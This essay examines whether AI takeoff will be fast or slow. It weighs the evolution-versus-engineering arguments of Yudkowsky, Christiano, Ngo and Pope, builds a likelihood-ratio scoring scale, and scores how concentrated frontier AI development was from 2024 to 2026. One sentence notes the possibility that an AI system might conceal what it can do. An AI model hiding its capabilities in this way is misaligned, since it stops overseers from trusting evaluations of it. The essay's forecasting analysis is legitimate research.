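# Does frontier AI development in 2024 to 2026 resemble evolution or engineering? Scoring the evidence for fast or slow takeoff

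## Human evolution and ordinary technology as comparisons for AI progress

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years. People have argued about which to expect since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on a blog. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the dispute, points out that a slow takeoff would give people time to test AI systems slightly below human level and to involve governments. A fast takeoff would leave them with whatever safety methods they already had.

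A frontier model is a very large neural network whose abilities are at or near the highest any developer has reached. The network is a program made of billions or more adjustable numbers. People use frontier models to write, program and do mathematics, and increasingly as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers first train the network to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, adjusting the numbers slightly after each error. They then train it to follow instructions and solve problems, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results they can score.

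Nobody has seen a takeoff, so people reason from other cases, mostly human evolution and ordinary technology. Animal brains improved for hundreds of millions of years without producing a species that could do anything like land on the Moon, and then a few million years of evolution turned an unremarkable line of apes into one that did. Most technology has improved more gradually. Ships, computers and chess programs got better in small steps, with each useful version following a slightly less useful one. Yudkowsky argues mainly from human evolution, while Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues mainly from ordinary technology.

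### The argument from the hominid line

Chimpanzees are far worse than humans at trading ideas, despite their genetic similarity. In Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008), an imaginary dialogue set before human civilisation, a sceptic reasons that chimpanzees should be 95 percent as good as hominids at trading ideas because they share 95 percent of their genome. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is the fullest attempt to draw a lesson for AI from this difference in ability.

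The argument starts from the similarity between human and chimpanzee brains, which have the same parts in much the same arrangement, although human brains are about four times as large. Humans have no extra engineering module that would explain the Moon landings, according to *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a recent restatement of the argument on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky argues that size alone cannot explain the difference in ability either. Natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement were enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, into *Homo sapiens*, the change would probably have taken much less than the roughly five million years it took. He concludes that most of the difference must lie in how the brain processes information.

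That change also had limits, which a standard result from population genetics helps estimate. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a whole population of size N, and it needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. For an advantage of 3 percent in a population of 500,000, the probability is 6 percent and the time is 875 generations. Many mutations can spread at once, but one that helps only where another is already common can't spread until the other is common. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees, which leaves time for a few hundred such steps in sequence.

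This modest biological change came with an enormous change in what the animal could do. Humans have nuclear weapons and spacecraft, which chimpanzees lack. The next premise is that natural selection did not become more effective at design along the way. Nothing as fundamental as the origin of sexual reproduction changed how it worked during the evolution of mammals. Improvements in the brain also did not become much harder to find, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

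Yudkowsky finds further support in the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. A mutation might let the brain do the same work with 19 percent instead of 20. If extra thinking had little further value, selection would then favour a smaller brain, freeing energy for the rest of the body. Hominid brains grew instead, so the benefit of extra thinking must have increased as the brain's design improved.

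The last premise applies the lesson to engineering. Engineers can hold a whole design in mind and adjust it to problems they foresee, which natural selection cannot do. That is why freely rotating wheels are common in machines and very rare in living things. Yudkowsky therefore expects engineers to avoid any steep rise in difficulty that natural selection did not face. Once they can build something with the intellect of an early hominid, they should be close to building a human intellect, and a modest addition may have a disproportionately large effect.

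The argument does not depend on any one mechanism. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky guesses at a cascade in which the ability to model other minds led to language, language led to politics, and politics rewarded cleverness even more. He also uses the first nuclear reactor as an example of a threshold. A reactor's behavior depends on the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If that number is below one, the reaction dies out, and if it is above one, the reaction grows without levelling off. Pulling a control rod out another twelve inches can raise the number from 0.9994 to 1.0006, so a smooth change in the input can abruptly change the outcome.

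All of this rests on a single case, and Yudkowsky weakens it by conceding that selection on hominid brains very probably intensified, because the more hominids did with their brains, the more their competition depended on brains. The large gap between humans and chimpanzees could then come from a great deal of selection at ordinary returns, without any threshold. The fossil record is better evidence against the opposite extreme, a world in which each gain in intelligence is exponentially harder to achieve than the last.

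### Christiano's reply

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues from engineering that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would therefore come before it, and would change the world almost as much. Chimpanzees seem to be a counterexample, because their design is close to ours but they have had far less effect on the world. Christiano replies that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution never selected them for it, a claim he and Yudkowsky debated in writing in 2021.

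Natural selection favoured whatever helped chimpanzees leave offspring, and doing science or passing on knowledge contributed little to that. The benefits of shared knowledge also go largely to the group, while selection acts mostly on individuals. Christiano argues that optimisation produces smooth progress on the measure being optimised but can produce very abrupt changes on any other. AI developers will optimise for usefulness, so it should rise fairly steadily, and systems of real but limited use should appear well before transformative ones. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs ever better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but a company that cared about profit would never have gone without one.

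Christiano also argues that the human case is limited evidence that intelligence is lumpy, meaning that small improvements in design sometimes bring very large gains in ability. Humans could have risen abruptly even without lumpiness, because evolution was selecting for other things. Suppose someone gives an abrupt rise a probability of one half without lumpiness. It can be at most twice as probable with lumpiness, since no probability exceeds one, so observing it can at most double the odds that intelligence is lumpy. For someone who finds Christiano's story less plausible and gives an abrupt rise a one in five chance without lumpiness, the odds can increase by at most a factor of five.

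In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky grants that the curve should look somewhat different when people deliberately optimise for generality. But he argues that chimpanzees cannot build a nuclear plant because they are not general, while selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals happened to yield human brains that could also do chemistry and metallurgy. He concludes that there must be a small change that opens many fields at once, whatever process finds it. He also denies that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology usually has even a tenth of the impact. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, added little to earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in Go-playing ability.

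It is hard to dispute that such a change exists somewhere among possible designs, since humans are an instance of it. But the human case provides little evidence about whether AI developers will find it before or after a long series of useful but less capable systems.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) divides Christiano's reply into two claims, both of which must be true for the reply to hold. The first is that some simple changes to chimpanzees, or to other animals, would have made them much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the first claim a 50 percent chance of being true and the second a 30 percent chance.

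One reason to doubt the first claim is that culture may be of little use until copying is reliable. If each learner copies a skill correctly nine times in ten, the skill passes along a chain of about ten people on average before someone garbles it. At 95 percent, the chain is twice as long. So when copying is already accurate, a small improvement greatly increases how much a population can accumulate. If this is what happened to humans, culture itself became useful abruptly, and would have done so even if evolution had selected directly for it.

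Ngo's doubt about the second question comes from the history of AI. The field largely dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*, and took a long time to return to them. Computing power keeps growing while researchers overlook an idea, so the idea may produce a much bigger gain when somebody tries it than it would have at first. Developers also tend to train for what they can measure and hope that wider ability follows, which makes them more like natural selection than Christiano's reply allows.

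Ngo's two figures, if treated as independent and multiplied, would give the reply only a 15 percent chance of holding. Ngo was unsure that the two questions captured the real disagreement, and so moved only slightly towards fast takeoff. One reader objected that what is selected for matters here, not how clever the selector is, since even engineers as blind as evolution would make steady gains if they kept choosing the more useful system. This seems right for improvements that come in small pieces, but it applies less well to ideas that nobody tries.

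### Culture as a one-time gain

Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, rejects the comparison with evolution for a different reason. Pope argues that the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks. In Pope's account, the brain had been improving steadily, and the abrupt change came when humans began teaching one another and so preserved some of what they learned. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes reach the next generation. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second over a generation of 20 years, or about 1.2 billion updates for each step of genetic change. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning carries over from each generation, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

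AI developers put much of their computing power into single large training runs, on text in which humans have already written down a great deal of what they know. They do not run a billion steps of training, delete the result and keep only a slight adjustment to the design, so they have no comparable waste of learning to eliminate. Pope concludes that human evolution gives no reason to expect a leap in AI. Pope still considers fast takeoff possible through AI systems that do AI research and help build their successors.

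Vinding (2020) reached a similar view in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, tracing the gap between chimps and humans to symbolic language and cumulative technology and calling it "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". Yudkowsky had taken this possibility seriously in 2013. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, a species crosses it only once, but humans may have barely crossed it. They pass on skills through slow speech and writing, whereas AI systems might copy themselves and transfer a skill whole. The printing press also raises a problem for the view that the gain cannot be repeated, because it came long after speech and writing and seems to have brought larger returns than either.

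The newer statement of the hominid argument, *If Anyone Builds It*, concedes that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, since AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start. It suggests that the missing piece could instead be something like long-term memory or continuous learning, but admits that nobody knows which of these, if any, is right. The best-understood cause of the human jump is therefore a poor guide to AI progress. Some other cause could still produce a jump, but the evidence for that has to come from AI itself.

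A comment beneath *Surprised by Brains* adds that a useful change to the brain could not spread from hominids to chimpanzees, because genes do not cross species boundaries, whereas people can copy one another's inventions. Whoever first found a powerful improvement in AI would keep the lead only until rivals could copy it.

Trading historical comparisons settles little, because AI can be compared both to the computer, which took decades of piecemeal work, and to the nuclear bomb, which went from impossible to able to destroy a city almost at once. Astral Codex Ten calls this back-and-forth "reference class tennis", where a reference class is the set of past cases used to predict a new one. Yudkowsky made much the same complaint in 2013 and wanted people to compare underlying causes instead. Pope compares causes in this way but disagrees with Yudkowsky.

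### The doubling test, jumps and pace

Christiano proposed a checkable test for slow takeoff based on world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. The test therefore checks whether the economy grows very rapidly before its growth becomes explosive. Christiano expected that it would, and put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

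The same four-to-one ratio can be applied to longer periods, and Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked through history for cases that broke the pattern. World output after 1300 comes close, because it doubled in the next 300 years but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. However, it had doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so the case does not strictly qualify.

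Smooth progress can still count as a fast takeoff under the test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI substitutes perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI matches human output. Over that year, AI output rises from one unit to three, and the total rises from two to four. Four years earlier, AI produced 1/81 of what humans did, so the total grew from about 1.01 units to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling, so the takeoff just barely counts as slow. If AI output grew fivefold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced a third as much as people. The total would have grown by only about a third in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

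Yudkowsky objects to using output at all because it could stay on trend until very late. Regulators can hold up self-driving cars for years, and an AI system might conceal what it can do. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, instead defines takeoff speed by ability, as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them.

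"Fast" and "slow" can describe two properties of AI progress, discontinuity and pace. A discontinuity, or jump, is a gain far above the earlier trend, measured by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivers at once. Pace is how much capability AI gains per calendar year, whether or not progress is smooth.

Suppose a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, has risen 10 points a year for a decade. In one future, a new model adds 40 points on release, a jump equal to four years of progress at the old rate, and the old rate then resumes. After three years the index is 70 points higher. In another future, developers release a slightly better model every month, and the yearly gain rises to 20 points, then 40, then 80. There is no jump, because each monthly gain is only about 6 percent larger than the one before, but after three years the index is 140 points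 higher.

The hominid argument is mainly an argument for a jump. Pope's remaining route to a fast takeoff, through AI systems that do AI research, mainly concerns the pace of progress. Christiano's slow takeoff is also faster than its name suggests. *Takeoff speeds* describes it as the case in which AI has a larger and earlier impact on the world, because useful intermediate systems are deployed before anyone builds a superhuman one.

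## The criteria and a scale for scoring them

Evolution and engineering differ in many ways, most of which have no bearing on how abruptly progress comes. Four differences do seem to matter, and for each there is a question that an observer of the AI industry could answer:

1. Concentration: how many independent developers are close to the best?
2. Openness: how quickly does knowledge spread, and can outsiders see the intermediate systems?
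3. Direct optimisation: does the process optimise directly for the ability of interest?
4. Feedback: do the products of the process speed up the process itself?

### How evolution and engineering answer

Evolution is the extreme case of concentration. Only one surviving lineage ever came near human ability, so no living animal fills the gap between a chimpanzee and a person. In most industries, several firms make products nearly as good as the leader's, so somebody usually releases a slightly worse version first and the record rises in small steps. When one project is far ahead, the size of the next step depends on what its backers choose to build. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Katja Grace could tell in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), it was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought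 it would be good.

Openness matters because a lead based on knowledge rarely lasts when rivals can copy it. Engineers read one another's papers, take rival products apart and change employers, whereas a useful change in the hominid brain stayed in the hominid line. Intermediate systems that everyone can see also give warning of what is coming. If they are hidden, progress that was gradual for insiders can look like a jump to everyone else. Christiano suggested in 2021 that technologies that seem to appear suddenly mostly come from big private projects whose staff keep quiet for a while, though he thought this was becoming rarer.

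Natural selection produced the ability to do science only as a by-product. Firms work mainly on what their customers pay for, although they also change many secondary features. People trying hard to improve something tend to find the easy gains early, but when nobody is trying, those gains accumulate, and progress can be abrupt once somebody has a reason to pursue them. For AI, the evidence is what developers train their models to do and how they choose between models.

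Feedback was weak in both cases. Better brains did not make natural selection work better. Engineers use computers to design computers, but people have done most of the thinking, so each generation of machines has sped up the next only somewhat. Strong feedback would speed up progress almost by definition, but it would produce a jump only if it fit years of work into the time between one system and its successor.

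### The scoring rule

The scores are likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. To update on the observation, a forecaster multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives some event a 20 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. The forecaster then learns something that is 1.5 times as probable if the event is coming as it is otherwise. The new odds are 1.5 to 4, and 1.5 divided by 5.5 is about 27 percent. The same sum gives the rest of the scale:

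| Likelihood ratio | Weight of the evidence | A 20 percent chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | strong, in favour | 43 percent |
| 2 | moderate, in favour | 33 percent |
| 1.5 | modest, in favour | 27 percent |
| 1.2 | slight, in favour | 23 percent |
| 1 | none | 20 percent |
| 0.67 | modest, against | 14 percent |
| 0.5 | moderate, against | 11 percent |
| 0.33 | strong, against | 8 percent |

High scores are hard to justify for features that are common with or without a jump. If half of all smoothly improving industries were as concentrated as frontier AI, concentration could score at most 2 in favor of a jump. Christiano applied the same reasoning to human evolution.

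Each criterion gets two scores, one for jumps and one for pace, because a feature can make a jump more likely without making progress faster, or the reverse. For jumps, the hypothesis is that at some point during takeoff AI gains at least ten years' worth of earlier progress at once, and the alternative is that it never does. For pace, the hypothesis is that AI gains much more capability per year during takeoff than in the years before, and the alternative is that it keeps improving at about the earlier rate.

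In the history of technology, large jumps ahead of trend and increases in the growth rate have each occurred without the other. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the earlier trend in ship size, but it did not start a period of faster growth. By many measures, forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), but the jump in output at the time was not much larger than those in nearby centuries.

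### How often past technologies jumped

A forecaster needs prior odds to use the rule. The AI Impacts investigation, which Grace's article summarises, is the most detailed attempt to measure how often technologies advance in sudden jumps. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of the tallest structure, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the energy of particle accelerators.

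The researchers looked specifically for jumps, and gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs (AI Impacts, 2019). They had no formal procedure for choosing among the suggestions and left around fifty unexamined or unfinished.

They measured each jump in years. For every new data point, they took the progress since the previous one, converted it into years at the past rate, and subtracted the years that had passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at that rate, and subtracting the five years leaves a jump of 95. Because of the subtraction, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all at once does not count as a jump.

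A jump of at least ten years counted as substantial, and one of at least a hundred years as large. A jump counted as robust if, in the researchers' judgment, it clearly broke with an established trend. Where the earlier data were sparse or noisy, a point could be far from the best-guess line without being very surprising.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one substantial jump, 15 had a large one, and 12 (32 percent) had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all of the large, robust jumps. One was the first nuclear weapon, which was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The two AI trends in the survey, computer chess and image recognition, had no jumps of ten years or more.

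These counts give very different starting rates when measured per year and as a share of progress. Large robust jumps happened about once per thousand years in the average trend, which is about a 1 percent chance per decade. But they made up about 14 percent of the progress in that trend. The share of progress suits takeoff better, since a takeoff would pack a great deal of progress into a short time. It implies roughly a one in seven chance that AI passes any given level of ability, such as that of the best human researchers, during a jump.

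That figure is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that they thought would contain jumps. Other errors could make it too low. The researchers studied some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. The annual rate also includes long stretches of ancient history with very few data points, and most of the jumps came after 1800. Many of the classifications were judgment calls. Grace would not have been surprised if further work had added or removed one or two of the ten events, but would have been surprised by a change of more than three.

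A starting probability of about 10 percent for a jump, or odds of 1 to 9, seems reasonable. The biased sample is a reason to go below 14 percent, but only a little, because a ten-year jump is easier to achieve than a hundred-year one.

The survey is less useful for scoring pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace warns that this was a quick observation and needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards. The survey does not give the chance that a particular technology will speed up in a particular decade, so the pace scores are easier to use as multipliers on a forecaster's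 existing odds.

The same data can show how to calculate a likelihood ratio from past cases. AI Impacts separated product features, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to the whole point of an activity, such as how much cotton one person can gin in a day. Product features made up 11 of the 15 trends with a large jump (73 percent) and five of the 23 trends without one (22 percent). Dividing 73 by 22 gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, so learning that a trend measures a product feature should roughly triple the odds that it contains a large jump. Learning that it measures something else should cut the odds to about a third of what they were.

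This supports the criterion of direct optimisation, because people usually put more effort into a product's main purpose than into its side features. None of the six trends in overall product performance had a large jump. But the sample is small, and the counts include jumps that were not robust. A different set of 38 trends could easily have given a ratio of 2 or 5. Few of the scores for AI will be based on even this much data, which is a good reason to keep most of them close to 1.

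### Ways the scoring can go wrong

Almost any history looks smooth on some measure. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually after 1903, but they could not compete for the Atlantic crossing record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The plane that won in 1919 averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, and the record jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the previous rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years for a short message, but it was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

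The choice of curve matters as much as the choice of measure. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity as a fixed date approaches. If all ships were on that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead.

There have already been disputes of this kind about AI. In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, was five or six years ahead of the trend in computer Go. He then reworked the figures using Elo ratings, a standard scale of playing strength, and settled on about ten years. Under the AI Impacts standard, five or six years is too small to count as a jump, while ten years is right at the threshold.

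Averages are especially likely to hide jumps. If a capability index were a simple average of twenty benchmarks, a 40-point jump on one would raise the index by only two points. The best protection is to choose the measure and the type of curve before looking at the result, and to check more than one measure.

Someone who expects a jump could just as easily choose criteria to fit that conclusion, by counting the secrecy of AI companies and ignoring the competition between them. All four criteria here come from arguments made by 2021, so nobody chose them to fit the events of 2024 to 2026. That is only partial protection, because anyone who scores them now knows roughly how AI progress went in those years.

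A forecaster can also check a score by asking what the opposite observation would have scored. If finding only a few developers near the frontier raises the odds of a jump, finding many would have to lower them. If the forecaster would have raised the odds in either case, the count is not evidence for a jump.

It is also a mistake to treat a feature as evidence of resemblance when neither comparison has it. Strong feedback is an example. If AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors, AI will differ in that respect from both the hominid line and shipbuilding. Strong feedback would then be little help in deciding which of the two AI resembles, though it could still matter a great deal for takeoff. There are no past cases to count, so its score has to come from measurements of AI research and models of how the feedback would work.

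Multiplying the scores together also assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful for features as closely linked as concentration and secrecy.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's answer

Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that comparisons with past cases settle very little about AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he told Hanson that no past situation was similar enough to use, and that people tend to pick analogies after deciding what the answer should be.

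Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) gives a fuller version of the argument. It starts with a case in which past results predict new ones very well. Students who expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before. Each new essay is like another ball drawn from the same barrel, so earlier essays are a good guide to the next.

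There is no clear set of past cases to compare AI with, so people choose different ones. Hanson looked at four earlier changes in the speed of growth, which came with animal brains, human hunters, farming and industry. From these he projected a future economy that doubles every one to two weeks. Another writer compared the idea of an intelligence explosion to past beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky would have chosen the origin of life and the point at which human design took over from evolution. Whatever happens, someone will be able to name a set of past cases that it resembles.

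Hanson replied in the comments that all forecasts rely on abstractions, and that the issue is how well grounded those abstractions are. Yudkowsky's forecasts relied on "intelligence" and "self-improving". Hanson wanted to know what those terms left out and how well others had done reasoning with them.

By 2021 Yudkowsky was applying the objection to the AI Impacts survey. He said bridge lengths were irrelevant, and compared the method to standing at the dawn of the hominids and using how high various species fly to estimate how surprising it would be for one to leave the atmosphere.

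Christiano argued that when something is obviously valuable, many people work on it, and that in fields with a lot of spending, most progress has been gradual by most measures. This argument does not depend on any likeness between bridges and minds. Another commenter had suggested that a small group might leap ahead in AI through a new technology few others were working on. Christiano replied that the same argument would apply to solar panels or rockets, so if it were sound, sudden advances should be common in the historical record. An exception needs a specific reason. Nuclear weapons were an exception because they drew on a new source of energy and needed a critical mass to work at all. Christiano did not think that Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction gave such a reason for AI.

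Christiano asked for an example other than nuclear weapons, and Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Christiano replied that the aeroplane had to improve a lot before it was important, and that aviation was becoming an industry as it did. This is close to the centre of their disagreement. Yudkowsky expects the decisive AI system to be a prototype that works where earlier ones did not, while Christiano expects it to come from an industry that has already spent enormous sums on slightly worse versions.

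Christiano has the better case on whether the survey is relevant. It measures how often people who are trying to improve something make a sudden leap, and AI developers are trying to improve something. But Yudkowsky is right that the survey cannot settle how fast takeoff will be. None of the 38 trends involved a technology that could take over the research, so the survey is reasonable for setting prior odds but poor for setting final ones.

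The two sides can also agree on a score while starting from different probabilities. Suppose one person begins with a 5 percent chance of a jump and another with 40 percent, and both accept evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of a jump. They end up at about 14 percent and 67 percent.

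## Scoring the concentration of frontier AI in a few companies

Frontier AI is closer to an ordinary industry than to the hominid line in how many rivals are near the leader, but how close depends on the measure. Possible measures include the number of developers whose best models nearly match the leader's, the computing power each developer uses, and the time freely available and Chinese models take to catch up.

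### Developers close to the best model

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, combines many benchmarks into a capability index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of seven points is worth about six months. In late May 2026, seven of the leading developers stood as follows:

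| Developer | Model | Score | Error range | Months behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1 to 164.1 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5 to 163.7 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 147.0 to 159.1 | 7.9 |
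| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 147.6 to 157.1 | 8.1 |

At least four developers were within four months of the best model, and the error ranges are wide enough that their order is uncertain.

The frontier was less crowded at the end of 2024. In Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, scored about 143 that December. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135 and the best Claude model 134, so OpenAI was roughly seven months ahead of both. This lead was recent, since OpenAI's GPT-4o had been about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also shrank quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139, about three months behind o1. A count from a single month can therefore make the industry look much more or much less concentrated than it usually is.

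Counting also treats a rival that found its methods independently the same as one that copied them, although only the first could have taken the lead on its own. It leaves out unreleased models too, so it could miss a larger lead.

### Shares of computing power

Computing power, or compute, gives some idea of which companies can take the next large step. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100.

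Economists often summarise shares like these with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly has an index of 1, and a market with n equal firms has an index of 1/n. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same concentration.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Share of the five | Share squared |
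|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 0.222 |

An index of 0.222 corresponds to about 4.5 firms of equal size. The estimate for Google DeepMind is very uncertain, ranging from 1.0 to 2.5 million, but even the top of that range only lowers the equivalent number of firms to about 4.1.

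The choice of which developers to include matters far more. The table leaves out the Chinese developers, which Epoch AI has not yet covered, and most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that around 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, of which these five developers had well under half. If thousands of small users shared the rest, the index for the whole world would be about 0.03, equivalent to 31 firms of equal size. The smaller group is the right one for asking who could build the next frontier model, because chips used to recommend adverts are not being used to build one. But the chips outside the group show that a newcomer with enough money could still rent a large fleet.

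OpenAI is the only one of the five companies to have disclosed its computing capacity over time, so its growth since 2023 is the best documented. It had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, nearly 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI chips only tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share rose. Anthropic seems to have grown at a similar rate, since it spent just over 40 percent as much as OpenAI on rented computing in both 2024 and 2025.

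Ownership of chips has become more concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. But ownership is a poor measure of control over frontier AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Google rents out much of its own, some of it to Anthropic. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre with around 300,000 H100-equivalents. Moving that many chips from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the table, with nothing else changed, would raise the index to 0.236. Because compute can change hands within months, a developer's share today is only weak evidence of its share when a takeoff begins.

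Compute is also an imperfect guide to ability. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eightieth of the computation that xAI had used for Grok 4 half a year earlier, yet Kimi scored slightly higher. Later developers can learn from what others have tried, and sometimes from the others' models.

### How far open-weight and Chinese models lag

An open-weight model is one whose trained numbers anyone can download and run. Epoch AI measures how far these models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and counts the days since the best model of any kind was last not significantly better. This lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

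The lag depends heavily on the word "significantly." Under this rule, an open model catches up with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of resampled scores. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag grows to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. None of these figures is wrong, but a forecaster who compares one developer's lag under the lenient rule with another's under the strict rule could easily mistake the difference in rules for a real change.

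Open models also do worse on tests that their developers could not prepare for. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten months where they are private. An evaluation by CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the same pattern in DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model appeared about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which was fixed in advance. It solved 97 percent of the problems in one mathematics competition, compared with 100 percent for GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44 percent, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5.

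Narrower measures from later in 2026 mostly fall between these extremes. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that a UK government institute had found the best open models four to seven months behind in hacking skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put that lag at six to seven months. The lag was about seven months on a test of following IKEA furniture assembly from photographs.

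Most of the best open models are Chinese, so the two lags overlap. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, every model that set a new record on Epoch AI's index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. More Chinese companies have since approached the frontier. CAISI had already noted this trend in November 2025, when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

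Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, drew attention in July 2026 by placing above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a popular ranking of text models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the US lead, usually estimated at six to 12 months, might have collapsed. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, compared the models on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but beat Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Since these were Moonshot's own benchmarks, the DeepSeek case is a reason to expect a larger gap on others.

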